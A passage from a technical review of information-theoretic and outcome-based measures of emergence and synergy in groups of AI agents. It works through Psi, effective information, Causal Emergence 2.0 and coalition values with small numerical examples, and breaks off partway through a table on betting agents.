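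Now suppose that all ten bits change at random from round to round, except that their parity always stays the same. Even the complete present state gives no information about any particular agent's next bit, but the present parity perfectly predicts the next parity. Rosas and colleagues call this causal decoupling, in which V and V′ share information that no single agent's bit carries at either time.

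The statistics cannot establish whether the agents preserve the parity collectively or one agent does it alone. Agent 10 might wait for the other nine to draw their bits, recall the previous parity, and choose its own bit to restore it. The log would be statistically identical, and the decoupling would still be complete.

Ordinary partial information decomposition cannot separate downward causation from causal decoupling, the two kinds of emergence, because it treats the group's future as a single target. Integrated information decomposition, whose full version appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025, divides the future as well as the present. With two agents, information in the present can be redundant, unique to agent 1, unique to agent 2 or synergistic, and it can take any of these four forms in the future, which makes 16 parts. For example, if agent 1's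 next bit is the XOR of both present bits, synergistic information becomes unique to agent 1. Emergence capacity is the sum of the four parts that start as synergy. Downward causation is the three of these that end as unique or redundant information in individual agents, and causal decoupling is the one that ends as synergy.

### The relation to integrated information

Mediano and colleagues note that causal decoupling is one component of integrated information, which some researchers have proposed as a measure of consciousness. The arithmetic does not depend on that proposal. In its whole-minus-sum form, integrated information is what the group's present reveals about its future, minus what each member reveals about its own:

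φ = I(X; X′) − Σ I(Xᵢ; Xᵢ′).

For two agents, this difference adds nine of the 16 parts and subtracts one. The nine are the seven that are synergistic at the start, at the end or both, and the two in which information unique to one agent becomes unique to the other. The subtracted part is the information that both agents have now and both still have later. It is included in each agent's prediction of itself, so the formula subtracts it twice, although the group's total contains it only once.

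This means φ can be positive without synergy like that in the parity example, and negative when there is plenty of shared memory. If two agents swap independent random bits every round, φ is 2 bits, because each agent's future depends entirely on the other. If they both keep the same bit, φ is 1 − 2 = −1. If each keeps its own independent bit and ignores the other, φ is 2 − 2 = 0. Zero is arguably the right value for two unrelated agents, but under minimum mutual information (MMI) the same pair has an emergence capacity of one bit, as in the previous section.

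### A criterion that needs no decomposition

Rosas and colleagues also derived a practical criterion, which uses only the macro signal's information about its own future and each member's information about that future:

Ψ = I(V; V′) − Σ I(Xᵢ; V′).

If Ψ is above zero, there is causal emergence. The proof takes three steps.

1. V depends only on X, so V cannot predict V′ better than X does: I(V; V′) ≤ I(X; V′). Therefore Ψ ≤ I(X; V′) − Σ I(Xᵢ; V′).
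2. Any information about V′ that is available from a single member appears at least once in the sum. What remains after subtracting the sum cannot exceed the information that no single member has, so Ψ ≤ Syn(X; V′).
3. V′ depends only on X′, so synergy about V′ should also count as synergy about X′: Syn(X; V′) ≤ Syn(X; X′), which is the emergence capacity.

For two agents, the quantity on the right in step 1 is the interaction information, which the previous section identified as a lower bound on synergy. Strictly, this chain shows only that the group has some emergent macro signal. But the counting argument in step 2 also works for V itself, because single members can provide at most Σ I(Xᵢ; V′) of the information V carries about V′.

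Rosas and colleagues describe the criterion as independent of the choice of decomposition, as long as the decomposition has a few basic properties. These conditions exclude more decompositions than that description suggests. Step 2 requires all parts to be non-negative. Step 3 fails for the measure of Bertschinger and colleagues, which assigns 1 bit of synergy to two independent bits when the target is their XOR, but none when the target is both bits.

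The next table applies the criterion to ten agents. The probabilities come from many runs with random starting states, because a bit that never varied across runs would carry no information. The last column relates to a correction explained below.

| What the ten agents do | Macro signal V | I(V; V′) | Sum over members | Ψ | Ψ after first correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw new bits, but parity persists | Parity | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
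| All keep the same bit | The shared bit | 1 | 10 | −9 | 0 |
| Both at once, with two bits each | Parity and shared bit | 2 | 10 | −8 | 1 |
| Each keeps its own independent bit | Number of ones | 2.71 | 0.77 | 1.94 | 2.63 |
| Each keeps its own independent bit | All ten bits | 10 | 10 | 0 | 9 |

In the first row, the parity predicts its own future and no single agent predicts it, so Ψ = 1 − 0 = 1 bit. In the second row, every agent carries the same bit. The macro signal has 1 bit of information about its future, and the formula subtracts that bit once for each of the ten agents, so Ψ = 1 − 10 = −9. The true synergy is zero, and the magnitude of Ψ mostly reflects the number of agents. For order 2, the formula subtracts the information of all 45 pairs, so the same group scores 1 − 45 = −44.

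The third row shows why the criterion is sufficient but not necessary. The group still has the persistent parity, with its full bit of synergy, but Ψ falls to −8 because the formula subtracts the shared bit repeatedly. With the parity alone as the macro signal, the same group would score +1. A negative value is therefore inconclusive. The criterion can also miss downward causation. When the parity determines agent 1's next bit and the other agents toss coins, the parity has no information about its own future, and Ψ is 0. Rosas and colleagues' separate criterion for downward causation compares how well V and the individual members predict each member's future.

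The fourth row is a bigger problem for using Ψ as a test for coordination. The agents never interact. Each keeps the bit it started with, and the macro signal is the tally of those bits. Ψ is 1.94 bits because the tally predicts itself perfectly, while any one agent's bit predicts little of it. Changing the redundancy measure cannot help because Ψ does not use one. Ψ correctly reflects that no single agent can predict the tally, but this can be true even if no agent has responded to another. To distinguish coordination from mere persistence, an analyst needs a null model of independent, persistent agents.

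Ψ can also be positive for the trivial reason that V does not depend on the members at all. The time of day, for example, can predict its own future while the members predict nothing about it. Riedl and Rosas warn against reading a positive Ψ as synergy when the sum over members vanishes. The sum also vanishes for the persistent parity, however, so a vanishing sum should prompt a closer look at V rather than automatic rejection.

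Rosas and colleagues tried the criterion on systems that most researchers already regard as emergent. One was the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off according to their neighbours, in which stable patterns travel across the grid like particles. The team set two particles on collision courses in 50,000 simulated runs on a grid of 225 cells. The macro signal recorded which types of particle were present, but not where they were. The mutual information between this signal and the types present 1,000 steps later was 0.99. Ψ was 0.58, so the individual contributions of the 225 cells added up to only about 0.41. The particle types also gave almost no information about any single cell's future (0.009 at most), which suggests causal decoupling.

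The other simulation was a flock of ten artificial birds, with the flock's centre of mass as the macro signal. Ψ was positive when the birds kept a moderate distance apart. When they scattered, the centre of mass no longer predicted its own future well. When they did not avoid one another, they circled in a rigid formation, and Ψ was negative because every bird carried much the same information about the centre.

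### Adding back what the formula subtracts too often

Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026), in *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*, set out to fix the negative values that redundancy produces. Information that all n members share appears n times in the sum, when subtracting it once would be enough. Their first correction adds the other n − 1 copies back:

Ψ₁ = Ψ + (n − 1) · Red(X₁, …, Xₙ; V′).

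Ten copies of one bit then score −9 + 9 = 0, and the mixed case in the table scores −8 + 9 = 1, which equals its synergy. Further corrections deal with information that only nine members share, then eight, and so on, each allowing for what the earlier ones have already restored. The full series takes n − 1 steps and ends at the first-order synergy, but an analyst can stop earlier to save computation.

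Sas and colleagues tested the method on the same model of ten birds and on six groups of ten ayu, a Japanese river fish, filmed from above in a shallow tank. They analysed 10,000 frames per group. They again used the centre of mass as the macro signal, and they measured redundancy with MMI.

| System | Ψ | Ψ after first correction |
|---|---|---|
| Birds, no avoidance (rigid circling) | −1.39 | 0.66 |
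| Birds, moderate avoidance | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Birds, strong avoidance (scattered) | 0.34 | Little change |
| Schooling fish | −0.01 | 0.98 |

The researchers had expected the fish to score above zero because they visibly school. The uncorrected criterion did not give a positive score, but the first correction brought the average close to 1. The corrected measure of downward causation remained negative, at −1.10.

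The correction requires a redundancy measure, and avoiding one was the criterion's main advantage. In the last row of the earlier table, ten agents each keep an independent bit, the macro signal is the full list, and Ψ is correctly 0. But because each agent has 1 bit of information about the list, MMI gives a redundancy of 1 bit when there is none. The correction adds this bit back nine times, so the group scores 9. Sas and colleagues justify MMI by its good behaviour in Gaussian systems, which may apply to fish trajectories but does not apply to agents that choose among a few discrete actions. For the fish, a useful comparison would combine individuals filmed in different tanks, since they cannot have coordinated.

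The full series of corrections also changed the ranking of the flocks. The rigid formation scored highest, and the score fell steadily as the birds became more independent. Sas and colleagues interpret this as emergence driven by redundancy, but want more simulations before drawing a firm conclusion. If this holds up, a high corrected score could mean that a group is moving in lockstep, which few people would call a capability that its members lack.

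### Learning the macro signal

All versions of Ψ need a macro signal. For a flock, the centre of mass is an obvious choice, but a team of agents writing software has no obvious equivalent. Rosas and colleagues had already used a trained model to obtain a macro signal from brain activity. They took 64-electrode recordings of a macaque performing a reaching task from the Neurotycho database, trained a decoder to predict its wrist position, and used the decoder's output as V. Ψ was 1.275 over 8 milliseconds and stayed positive up to about 0.2 seconds. A wrist hardly moves in 8 milliseconds, so the output of any accurate decoder would have predicted its own next value well.

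According to Riedl and Rosas, McSharry and colleagues showed in 2024 that Ψ can serve as a training objective. A learning algorithm adjusts the rule that computes V from the members' states and keeps the changes that increase Ψ, so the analyst no longer has to guess the macro signal in advance.

This removes one arbitrary choice, but the algorithm searches for any signal that scores high, regardless of what produces the score. Given ten stubborn voters, it could settle on their vote tally. It could also find patterns that exist only in the training log. A learned macro signal therefore needs to be tested on new data and compared with the best signal that the same algorithm can find among agents that do not interact.

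### The case for a synergy standard in AI

Riedl and Rosas draw on this theory to propose synergy about task-relevant outcomes as a standard for AI. They want it to cover interactions inside a model, teams that outperform single agents, and people who do better with an AI system than without one. The standard does not depend on a benchmark's scoring method, so it avoids Schaeffer and colleagues' objection to claims about emergent abilities.

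The new standard is narrower than the 2020 definition in one respect and broader in another. It excludes a persistent parity unrelated to the group's task, which the 2020 definition counts as causally emergent. It also covers cases where two agents' bits jointly determine a one-off answer, although no macro signal persists. The emergence capacity test for pairs of agents falls between the two, because its target is the pair's joint next state, which may or may not matter to the task.

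Riedl and Rosas state synergy as a necessary condition, but in their worked example on people and AI they treat it as sufficient. The example reinterprets a study by Riedl and Ben Weidmann in which people answered questions alone and with an AI system. People improved with the system's help even on questions that it could not answer alone, so Riedl and Rosas infer that the gain did not come from information unique to the AI. On hard questions that neither could answer alone, they conclude that almost all of the remaining gain must be synergy. They also count it as synergy when the system merely prompts someone to remember a fact, because the knowledge appears only when the two work together.

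The gain from working together is real, but the solo scores do not show how the information behind it was divided. When the questions are selected because the AI always gets them wrong, its solo score is constant and so carries no information. The conversation still varies, and one of the AI's remarks could contain most of the answer even if its final answer was wrong.

They also claim that synergy requires differentiated parts, because synchronised or cloned parts can provide only redundancy. This is true of agents whose states are always the same. But agents that run the same model can still be in different states, like the two agents in the XOR example, which follow identical rules.

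Riedl and Rosas concede to those who prefer simpler quantities, such as mutual information or O-information, that full decomposition is demanding and that other estimators will often be more practical. They defend the decomposition as a vocabulary for specifying what those estimators capture. This defense is persuasive as far as it goes, but a vocabulary cannot be falsified, so the promise of a falsifiable criterion depends on the estimators. Another objection is that attention heads, teams of agents and human-AI pairs are different phenomena. Riedl and Rosas reply that the mechanisms differ but the ways of combining information may be similar, and that experiments will show whether the comparison is more than an analogy.

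An older view defines emergence by novelty rather than by information. McKenzie (2025) takes this view in *Emergence*, where the defining characteristic is that the whole has a property its parts lack, as water is wet although a single molecule is not. He lists irreducibility and unpredictability among the features that researchers associate with emergence, but considers it unproven that either is necessary or sufficient for novelty. By the novelty standard, ten agents that all keep the same bit have an emergent property, because no agent can have consensus alone, although their Ψ is −9 and their synergy is zero. The information-theoretic standard would exclude many cases that scientists now call emergent.

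The remaining alternatives are frameworks for describing the structure of interactions or finding useful large-scale variables. Riedl and Rosas consider these complementary because none classifies information about a target as unique, redundant or synergistic. One is the 2013 theory of Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi, which also uses the term "causal emergence" but defines it in terms of interventions.

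## Emergence as stronger causation at a coarser scale

Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi compare a detailed and a coarser description of the same system, rather than a group with its members. In their theory, causal emergence occurs when the coarser description has the stronger causal relations. Testing for it requires interventions, in which an experimenter sets the system's state and observes what follows.

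Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, motivates the idea with a thermostat that reads 20°C. The state of every air particle in the room would be enough to predict the reading, but that exact arrangement was not necessary, because many others would have produced the same reading. The room's temperature was necessary, so Hoel concludes that it is the better answer to what caused the reading.

### Effective information

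Let X be the system's present state, one of n possible states, and X′ its next state. Effective information (EI) is the mutual information between them when an experimenter picks X at random, with the same chance for every state:

EI = I(X; X′) = H(X′) − H(X′|X).

Setting variables at random removes correlations between them that aren't causal. In the blog post *a primer on causal emergence*, Hoel points out that swimwear sales in June could predict air-conditioner sales in July, although changing swimwear sales would not change air-conditioner sales. Interventions also supply variation that logged data may lack.

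EI can be at most log₂ n bits. It falls below that if the same state can lead to several next states, or if different states lead to the same one. Determinism measures freedom from the first problem, and degeneracy measures the extent of the second:

determinism = 1 − H(X′|X) / log₂ n

degeneracy = 1 − H(X′) / log₂ n

EI = (determinism − degeneracy) × log₂ n.

An agent might have four states. In three of them it is working (reading, writing or testing), and its next state is equally likely to be any of these three. In the fourth it has halted, and it stays there. If an experimenter puts the agent in each state with probability ¼, each state also has probability ¼ at the next step, so H(X′) is 2 bits. The next state is uncertain only when the agent starts in a working state, so H(X′|X) = ¾ · log₂ 3 ≈ 1.19 bits. EI is therefore 2 − 1.19 ≈ 0.81 bits.

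Grouping the three working states gives a coarser description with two states, "working" and "halted", each of which always leads to itself. Setting the system to each state half the time gives an EI of 1 − 0 = 1 bit. The system is causally emergent under the 2013 theory, with a gain of 0.19 bits.

| Description | EI (bits) | Determinism | Degeneracy | Determinism minus degeneracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
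| Four separate states | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0 | 0.41 |
| Reading and writing grouped | 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.58 |
| All three working states grouped | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Reading grouped with halted, writing with testing | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.08 |

The last row shows that grouping does not always raise EI; here it does so only when it merges states that do the same thing. The gain grows with the number of interchangeable states. *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns* (Dewhurst, 2020) discusses a version with seven roaming states and one fixed state. It reports the detailed EI as 0.18 of the 3-bit maximum, or 0.54 bits. Grouping again raises EI to 1 bit.

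The example involves one agent, so a positive result in this theory is not evidence that a group has anything its members lack, which is what the synergy school tries to detect.

### What Causal Emergence 2.0 changes

Hoel's 2025 revision addresses two faults he finds in the original theory: EI misses some cases he thinks should count as emergence, and the theory picks out a single best scale and ignores the rest.

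The first fault comes from the factor log₂ n, which raises the EI of descriptions with many states. Suppose eight states form two blocks of four, and the system moves at random within its block and never leaves it. The EI of the eight-state description is 3 − 2 = 1 bit. Grouping each block into one state also gives 1 bit, so there is no emergence under the 2013 theory. The revision drops the factor and compares determinism minus degeneracy, which rises from 0.33 to 1 when the states are grouped.

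Hoel derives this score from two simpler quantities, sufficiency and necessity, which he argues underlie most measures of causation. The sufficiency of a cause c for an effect e is P(e|c), the chance that e follows c. Its necessity is 1 minus the chance that e follows when the system starts in some other state. In the four-state example, the sufficiency of reading for writing is ⅓. Writing follows the other three states 2/9 of the time on average, so the necessity of reading is 7/9. After grouping, the sufficiency and necessity of "working" for "working" are both 1. Determinism generalises sufficiency, and low degeneracy generalises necessity.

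To cover several scales, the analyst moves from the detailed description to the coarsest useful one and records the gain at each step. In the table, grouping reading and writing adds 0.17, and adding testing to the group adds another 0.42. The total of 0.59 is the system's causal emergence in the new sense. Hoel also defines emergent complexity, which is the entropy of the gains after dividing each by their total. It is high when many scales contribute. He compares two eight-state systems, each made of two blocks of four states. The emergent complexity is 1.67 bits in the system where the states within each block are interchangeable. It rises to 2.07 bits in the system where one state in each block behaves differently from its neighbours, because this creates structure at an intermediate scale.

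The next table applies both versions to ten agents with one bit each and gives Ψ, the synergy school's practical criterion, for comparison.

| What the ten agents do | Macro signal | Detailed EI | EI of macro signal | Gain, 2025 version | Ψ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw new bits, but parity persists | Parity | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Each keeps its own independent bit | Number of ones | 10 | 3.46 | 0 | 1.94 |
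| All copy agent 1, which keeps its bit | Agent 1's bit | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |

In the second row, Hoel's approach avoids a mistake that Ψ can lead to. Agents that ignore one another and never change already have perfect causal relations at the detailed level, so counting their ones adds nothing. In the third row, Ψ does better. One agent determines every outcome and its bit alone is the macro signal, yet emergence under the 2025 version is as high as for the persistent parity. This result reflects the fact that nine of the ten bits have no effect on what happens next, which is useful to know about a team but is close to the opposite of a collective capability.

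### Macro levels that run by their own rules

Two related approaches ask whether a macro signal can be followed without looking underneath it. Lionel Barnett and Anil Seth call a macro signal V dynamically independent if the detailed state adds nothing to what V already reveals about its own future:

I(X; V′ | V) = 0.

For the agent with four states, "working or halted" qualifies, because knowing which kind of work it is doing does not help to predict whether it will halt. All three macro signals in the last table qualify too. Agent 1's bit does not qualify in a group where agent 1 adopts the parity of everyone's bits, because predicting it requires the other nine bits. *Multivariate Granger Causality and Generalized Variance* (2010) proposed a forerunner called causal independence and a search for the macro variables that come closest to it.

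A macro variable can satisfy dynamical independence trivially, by being random. If every agent tosses a coin each round, nothing predicts the number of heads in the next round, so knowing the agents' detailed state adds nothing. *Software in the natural world* (2024), by Rosas and colleagues, acknowledges that noise can pass the test without any causal structure, and extends the framework to examine what a macro level computes.

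The extension uses causal states, a concept from computational mechanics. Two histories belong to the same causal state if they lead to the same forecast. The causal states and the transitions between them make up the smallest machine that predicts the process as well as possible. A macro level is computationally closed if merging causal states of the detailed level's machine yields the macro level's machine. Software is the guiding analogy, since a programmer can predict what a program will do next without tracking voltages in the chip.

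In the four-state example, histories that end in reading, writing or testing all give the same forecast, so the detailed process has only two causal states, the same two that grouping produced. For the coin-tossing agents, the machine has one state, which shows that nothing is being computed.

Hoel objects that closure shows only that a coarser description is valid, not that it adds anything. If each of eight states always leads back to itself, grouping them into two blocks of four gives a consistent macro level, but the gain is zero because the detailed description was already fully deterministic and non-degenerate. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining*, also treat closure and improvement as separate conditions, pointing out that collapsing every state into one meets a consistency requirement but leaves nothing to describe. For someone who only wants to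 monitor a network of agents, though, closure may be the more useful property, because it would mean that a few summary variables are enough to forecast the network's course at that level.

### Where the gain comes from

The main objection to effective information (EI) is that the gain from grouping comes from the experimenter's choice of weights. The experimenter sets the four-state agent to "halted" a quarter of the time in the detailed description and half the time in the grouped one. When both descriptions use the same weights, they have the same EI, which is 1 bit with the grouped weights (½ for halted and ⅙ for each kind of work) and 0.81 bits with the detailed weights.

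With common weights, a coarser description can tie with the detailed one but never carry more information, because the detailed state determines which group it belongs to.

Hoel replies that each scale needs its own weights. Otherwise, to judge how strongly a light switch controls a bulb, a scientist would have to weight "on" and "off" by the number of atomic arrangements that realise each. His *When the map is better than the territory* (2016) offers a second defence, based on Shannon's channel capacity, which is the most information a noisy channel can carry when the sender uses its inputs in the best proportions. By analogy, a system has a causal capacity, and some systems reach it only under a coarse description. In the example, the capacity is 1 bit, but weighting the four detailed states equally achieves only 0.81 bits. This is a sensible account of why the grouping helps, but it also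 implies that the improvement lies in how the experimenter intervenes.

Another reply is that the result does not depend on EI. *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (Comolatti and Hoel, 2022) examined more than a dozen measures from fields including philosophy, statistics and genetics, and found cases of causal emergence with all of them. A later version, *Consilience in Causation*, adds that EI was the most conservative of these measures. Hoel says that the 2025 scores can show gains even when both scales use the frequencies with which states actually occur.

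The four-state agent shows how that is possible. With the grouped weights at both scales, determinism minus degeneracy still rises from 0.5 to 1. The information is 1 bit at both scales, but it is divided by the 2-bit maximum for four states in the detailed score and by 1 in the grouped score. The robust result is that the coarse description wastes fewer of its distinctions. An analyst can inflate such a gain by starting with useless detail. If the log also records a random tag that changes at every step, the agent has eight states instead of four, its detailed score under even weights falls from 0.41 to 0.27, and the apparent emergence grows, although the agent behaves as before. Logs of language-model agents contain a lot of incidental wording that could have the same effect.

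Critics also complain that maximising EI can favour a grouping that distorts what an intervention would do. Suppose reading and writing still never lead to a halt, but testing leads to each of the four states, including halting, with equal chance. EI is 0.69 bits for the detailed description and 0.79 bits when all three kinds of work are grouped together, which is more than any other grouping gives. The coarse description puts the chance of halting after "working" at 1 in 12. The actual chance is zero after reading or writing and 1 in 4 after testing, so an operator who relied on the average would misjudge all three.

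The 2025 version would reject this grouping. Hoel starts simulated walks from every state, compares the detailed and coarse predictions over five steps, and discards any grouping where the two differ at all. This answers the objection for systems whose rules are known exactly. But probabilities estimated from a finite log will almost never match exactly, so an analyst of real agents would have to tolerate some discrepancy and justify how much.

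Dewhurst argues that every intervention at the coarse level is also an intervention at the detailed level, because nobody can set an agent to "working" without putting it in some particular working state. Only the description changes, so he concludes that the theory supports epistemic emergence, a more informative way to describe and control a system, rather than new causal powers. Aaronson, in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, read Hoel's earlier work as claiming that scientific reductionism is false. In the 2025 paper, Hoel accepts that the coarse level can be fully reducible to the detailed one but denies that the gain in causal strength is reducible. Dewhurst's reading is easier to defend given the tie under common weights. It still leaves the theory with a practical use, because an operator who wants to control a system has good reason to look for the level at which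 interventions have predictable results.

### What it would take to apply this to agents

The approach needs a transition model, a table that gives the probability of every next state from every present one. For ten agents with two states each, this table has more than a million entries, and describing a language-model agent with only two states is a drastic simplification. If the recorded states leave out earlier conversation, the same recorded state may lead to different results for reasons that the transition model cannot represent.

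Calculating EI also requires a way to set the agents' states, including states they never reach by themselves. Suppose a log shows ten agents all holding the same bit in every round. Each agent may be keeping its own bit, in which case the detailed EI is 10 bits, or all of them may be copying agent 1, in which case it is 1 bit. Both rules produce the same log, so an experimenter has to make the agents disagree to tell which one they follow. *Flickering Emergences* describes EI as a statistical approximation of experimental intervention, but giving observed states equal weight cannot supply transitions that nobody observed. Intervening is easier with software agents than with neurons, because an experimenter can save an agent's context, edit it and run the agent again.

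The remaining requirement is a justified grouping of the joint states. Three agents with two states each have eight joint states, which can be grouped in 4,140 ways. A fourth agent raises the number to more than 10 billion. *Neural Information Squeezer for Causal Emergence* identifies the search through possible groupings as the main obstacle to finding causal emergence from data alone. Hoel suggests a shortcut that applies a standard matrix decomposition to the transition table to estimate the gain without trying every grouping. Liu and Zhang argue that a claim of emergence is always relative to a grouping and to the property that the grouping improves. They also argue that choosing the best grouping guarantees neither a unique answer nor emergence.

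A high score might also reflect only good engineering. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, observe that all engineered systems must screen off irrelevant microscopic details. If a developer makes a team of agents cycle through planning, coding and review, those stages will form a strong macro level regardless of how the agents word their messages. The score cannot distinguish this imposed structure from organisation that the agents developed on their own.

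Hoel proposes applications to AI interpretability and safety, such as analysing the structure of deep neural networks at several scales. He cites earlier research in which EI changed as artificial neural networks learned. The 2025 paper's own demonstrations are small simulated systems, none made up of AI agents. Softmax, an AI company, funded the paper.

*A Threshold Model of Fault Propagation in AI-Native Software Ecosystems* (Russo, 2026) makes the most concrete proposal for agents. Russo studies code repositories where many coding agents have changes open at once, and asks whether engineers should track faults one location at a time or by groups of dependent locations, such as a module and the code that calls it. Each state is a combination of correct and faulty locations, and each step is one cycle of integrating new changes into the repository. Russo predicts that a description using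 groups will have more EI than one that tracks each location separately.

Russo's worked example has two locations, and a fault in either spreads to both within one cycle. The detailed description has four states, three of which lead to "both faulty", so its EI is 0.811 bits. Counting faults instead gives three states (none, one or two) and an EI of 0.918 bits. Russo notes that the gain of 0.107 bits disappears when both descriptions use the same weights, and that it doesn't imply any information absent from the detailed state. EI also depends on how the states are grouped. Distinguishing only "no faults" from "any faults" would give 1 bit, which illustrates why he wants researchers to fix the groups from the code's dependency structure before they see any outcomes.

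He also requires them to test their estimators on artificial rules with known answers. If the number of faults stays the same but their locations change randomly, the estimator must find a gain. With two locations, the correct values are 1.5 bits for the detailed description and 1.58 bits for the count. If every fault stays where it is, the detailed description has 2 bits and the estimator must find no gain. On real data, a positive result would require the whole 95% confidence interval for the gain to lie above zero.

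Russo mapped which of 33,105 changes by coding agents in 2,731 repositories were open at the same time and touched the same files, but he did not measure EI. The agent experiments that Riedl and Rosas discuss use information decomposition, so they don't provide EI values either.

A pilot in Russo's study shows how hard the interventions could be. He wanted to estimate how often a fault passes from one change to another. Like EI, this requires an intervention, in this case planting a fault and observing what follows. He selected 20 pairs of overlapping changes and reconstructed 17, but none yielded a valid measurement. Some had no suitable place for a fault, while others had conflicting changes or no working tests. More fundamentally, the method replayed recorded changes, which cannot react to a fault, so Russo recommends that future estimates use live agents.

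## Measuring the group by what its coalitions achieve

The outcome-based approach also involves experiments on live agents, but the experimenter varies the group's membership instead of setting the agents' states. The experimenter gives the same task to the whole group, some of its subsets and its best member, then compares their scores. This doesn't require a redundancy measure, a macro signal or a grouping of states. Several of the information measures give positive scores to agents that ignore one another and never change. Under the outcome-based approach, such agents show a gain only if combining what they hold helps with the task.

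### Team gain and the choice of baseline

The simplest way to calculate team gain is to subtract the best member's solo score from the group's score. In *Towards a Science of Collective AI*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead divide the group's performance by the best that a single agent can achieve with the same total resources. They count a ratio above 1 as genuine collaboration. Equal resources matter because a group of five makes at least five times as many model calls as one agent making a single attempt, and extra attempts can help even when the agents don't communicate.

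Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, audited nine published studies to see how much the baseline affects the result. A multi-agent system beat a single pass by one model in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these the gain disappeared against a baseline that sampled the model repeatedly. In one of the audited studies, by Choi and colleagues, a single run was right 67.0% of the time on average and five debating agents were right 71.5% of the time, an apparent gain of 4.5 points. But a majority vote over the five agents' first answers, taken before any debate, was right 74.7% of the time, so the debate lowered the group's accuracy by about 3 points.

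It is hard to give a group and its baseline exactly equal budgets, since tokens, time, money and tool calls seldom all match. Under Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's rule, a baseline can rule out a gain if it used no more resources than the group, and can support one only if it used at least as much.

### Coalition values

The value of a coalition S, written v(S), is the score when only the members of S do their usual work and a baseline agent replaces everyone else. Suppose agent A writes patches for software bugs and agent B tests and corrects them. The baseline is an agent that returns nothing. Together they fix 70% of the bugs, A without B fixes 40%, B without A fixes 10%, and two empty agents fix none. If A does no better with the whole budget to itself, the team gain is 70 − 40 = 30 points. The interaction score compares what the two add together with what each adds separately:

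v(A,B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(neither) = 70 − 40 − 10 + 0 = 20 points.

B adds 10 points to an empty group but 30 to a group that already includes A. A group's values are supermodular if every member adds at least as much to a larger coalition as to any smaller coalition inside it:

v(S ∪ {a}) − v(S) ≤ v(T ∪ {a}) − v(T), whenever T contains S and a belongs to neither.

Submodularity is the reverse inequality, and means that members bring diminishing returns.

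The next table adds the two-agent cases from earlier sections. The group has to name the target, and a random guesser replaces any agent left out of the coalition.

| Case (scores in %) | Neither | A | B | Both | Team gain | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch writer and tester | 0 | 40 | 10 | 70 | 30 | +20 |
| XOR | 50 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 50 | +50 |
| Copy | 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | −50 |
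| Answer split between agents, all or nothing | 25 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 50 | +25 |
| Answer split between agents, half marks for each bit | 50 | 75 | 75 | 100 | 25 | 0 |

The last two rows describe the same agents with the same information but score them differently. All-or-nothing scoring makes each bit more useful to a group that already has the other, so the interaction is positive. Awarding half marks removes the interaction. Schaeffer and colleagues' objection about scoring metrics therefore applies to interaction scores too.

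In larger groups, the interaction between two agents also depends on who else is present. Suppose any two of three agents can reconstruct a password, and a group scores 100 for recovering it and 0 otherwise. Without agent 3, agents 1 and 2 have an interaction of 100 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +100, because neither can recover the password alone. With agent 3 present, their interaction is 100 − 100 − 100 + 0 = −100, because agent 3 needs only one of them. An analyst who only ever removes agents from the full group would conclude that agents 1 and 2 are redundant.

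### Replacing agents with a baseline

In *MACIE*, Weinberg (2025) uses these comparisons to explain the behaviour of agents trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). An agent's contribution is the group's score minus the score with that agent replaced. In the bug-fixing example, A contributes 60 points and B contributes 30. These add up to 90, more than the 70 points available to share, because each figure includes the 20 points that depend on both agents.

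Shapley values, from game theory, correct this. They average what an agent adds over every order in which the group could assemble, which gives A 50 points and B 20. This is a reasonable way to divide credit, but it doesn't show how the agents interact. In the table, each agent gets 25 points above the baseline in both the XOR case and the copy case.

Weinberg therefore adds a separate score for pairs. As printed, the formula is the group's score, minus the score with both agents replaced, minus each agent's contribution. For the bug-fixing pair this is 70 − 0 − 60 − 30 = −20, which has the right size but the wrong sign. Weinberg takes positive values to mean cooperation, so under the printed formula two agents with identical answers would count as cooperating and the XOR pair as interfering with each other.

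MACIE's synergy index compares the whole group's score with the sum of the scores that each member achieves when random agents replace the others. Weinberg tested it on four small simulations with two or three agents each. The highest value, 0.461, which Weinberg describes as "substantial emergent intelligence", came from a task in which three agents spread out to cover three landmarks without colliding. But every agent in that task had a negative contribution, meaning that the group would have scored better with a random agent in its place. Every agent also had a negative contribution in a traffic-light simulation, the only other task with a clearly positive index.

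A likely reason is that both tasks penalise failure, so scores start below zero. If every coalition scored −10, the solo scores of three agents would add up to −30, and the group would appear to beat its members by 20 points even though no agent had any effect. Subtracting the all-baseline score from every value first would remove this problem.

Besides real reruns, Weinberg's MACIE uses a statistical model, fitted to records of past episodes, to simulate how the other agents would react if one were replaced. The estimated contributions are therefore only as accurate as this model, which explained about 71% of the variance on average.

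### A test with betting agents

Qian (2026), in *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, measured coalition values using the language model Claude Opus 4.8, and publicly fixed the predictions and pass marks before the runs. The hidden state of the world was three random bits. Each agent saw a signal about it and stated a probability for each of the eight possible states. A coalition's value was the rate at which its wealth would grow if it bet according to its stated probabilities. This rate is in nats, which use natural logarithms, so one bit is ln 2, or 0.693 nats.

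This choice of score connects the outcome-based approach to the formulas in the first section. If a coalition reads its signals perfectly, its growth rate equals the mutual information between those signals and the world. The interaction score for two agents then equals their interaction information. The scoring scale is no longer arbitrary, but redundancy and synergy can still cancel each other out.

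It also means that theory already predicts how perfect readers would perform. When the agents' signals are independent once the state of the world is known, interaction information cannot be positive, so coalitions must show constant or diminishing returns. It was not known whether a language model would come close to this.

| What the agents see (values in nats) | One agent | A pair | All agents | Ideal for all agents |
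|---|---|---|---|---|
| A different bit each | 0.693 | 1.386 | 2.079 | 2.079 |
| A different two of the three bits each | 1.301 to 1.386 | 2.079 | 1.769 | 2.079 |
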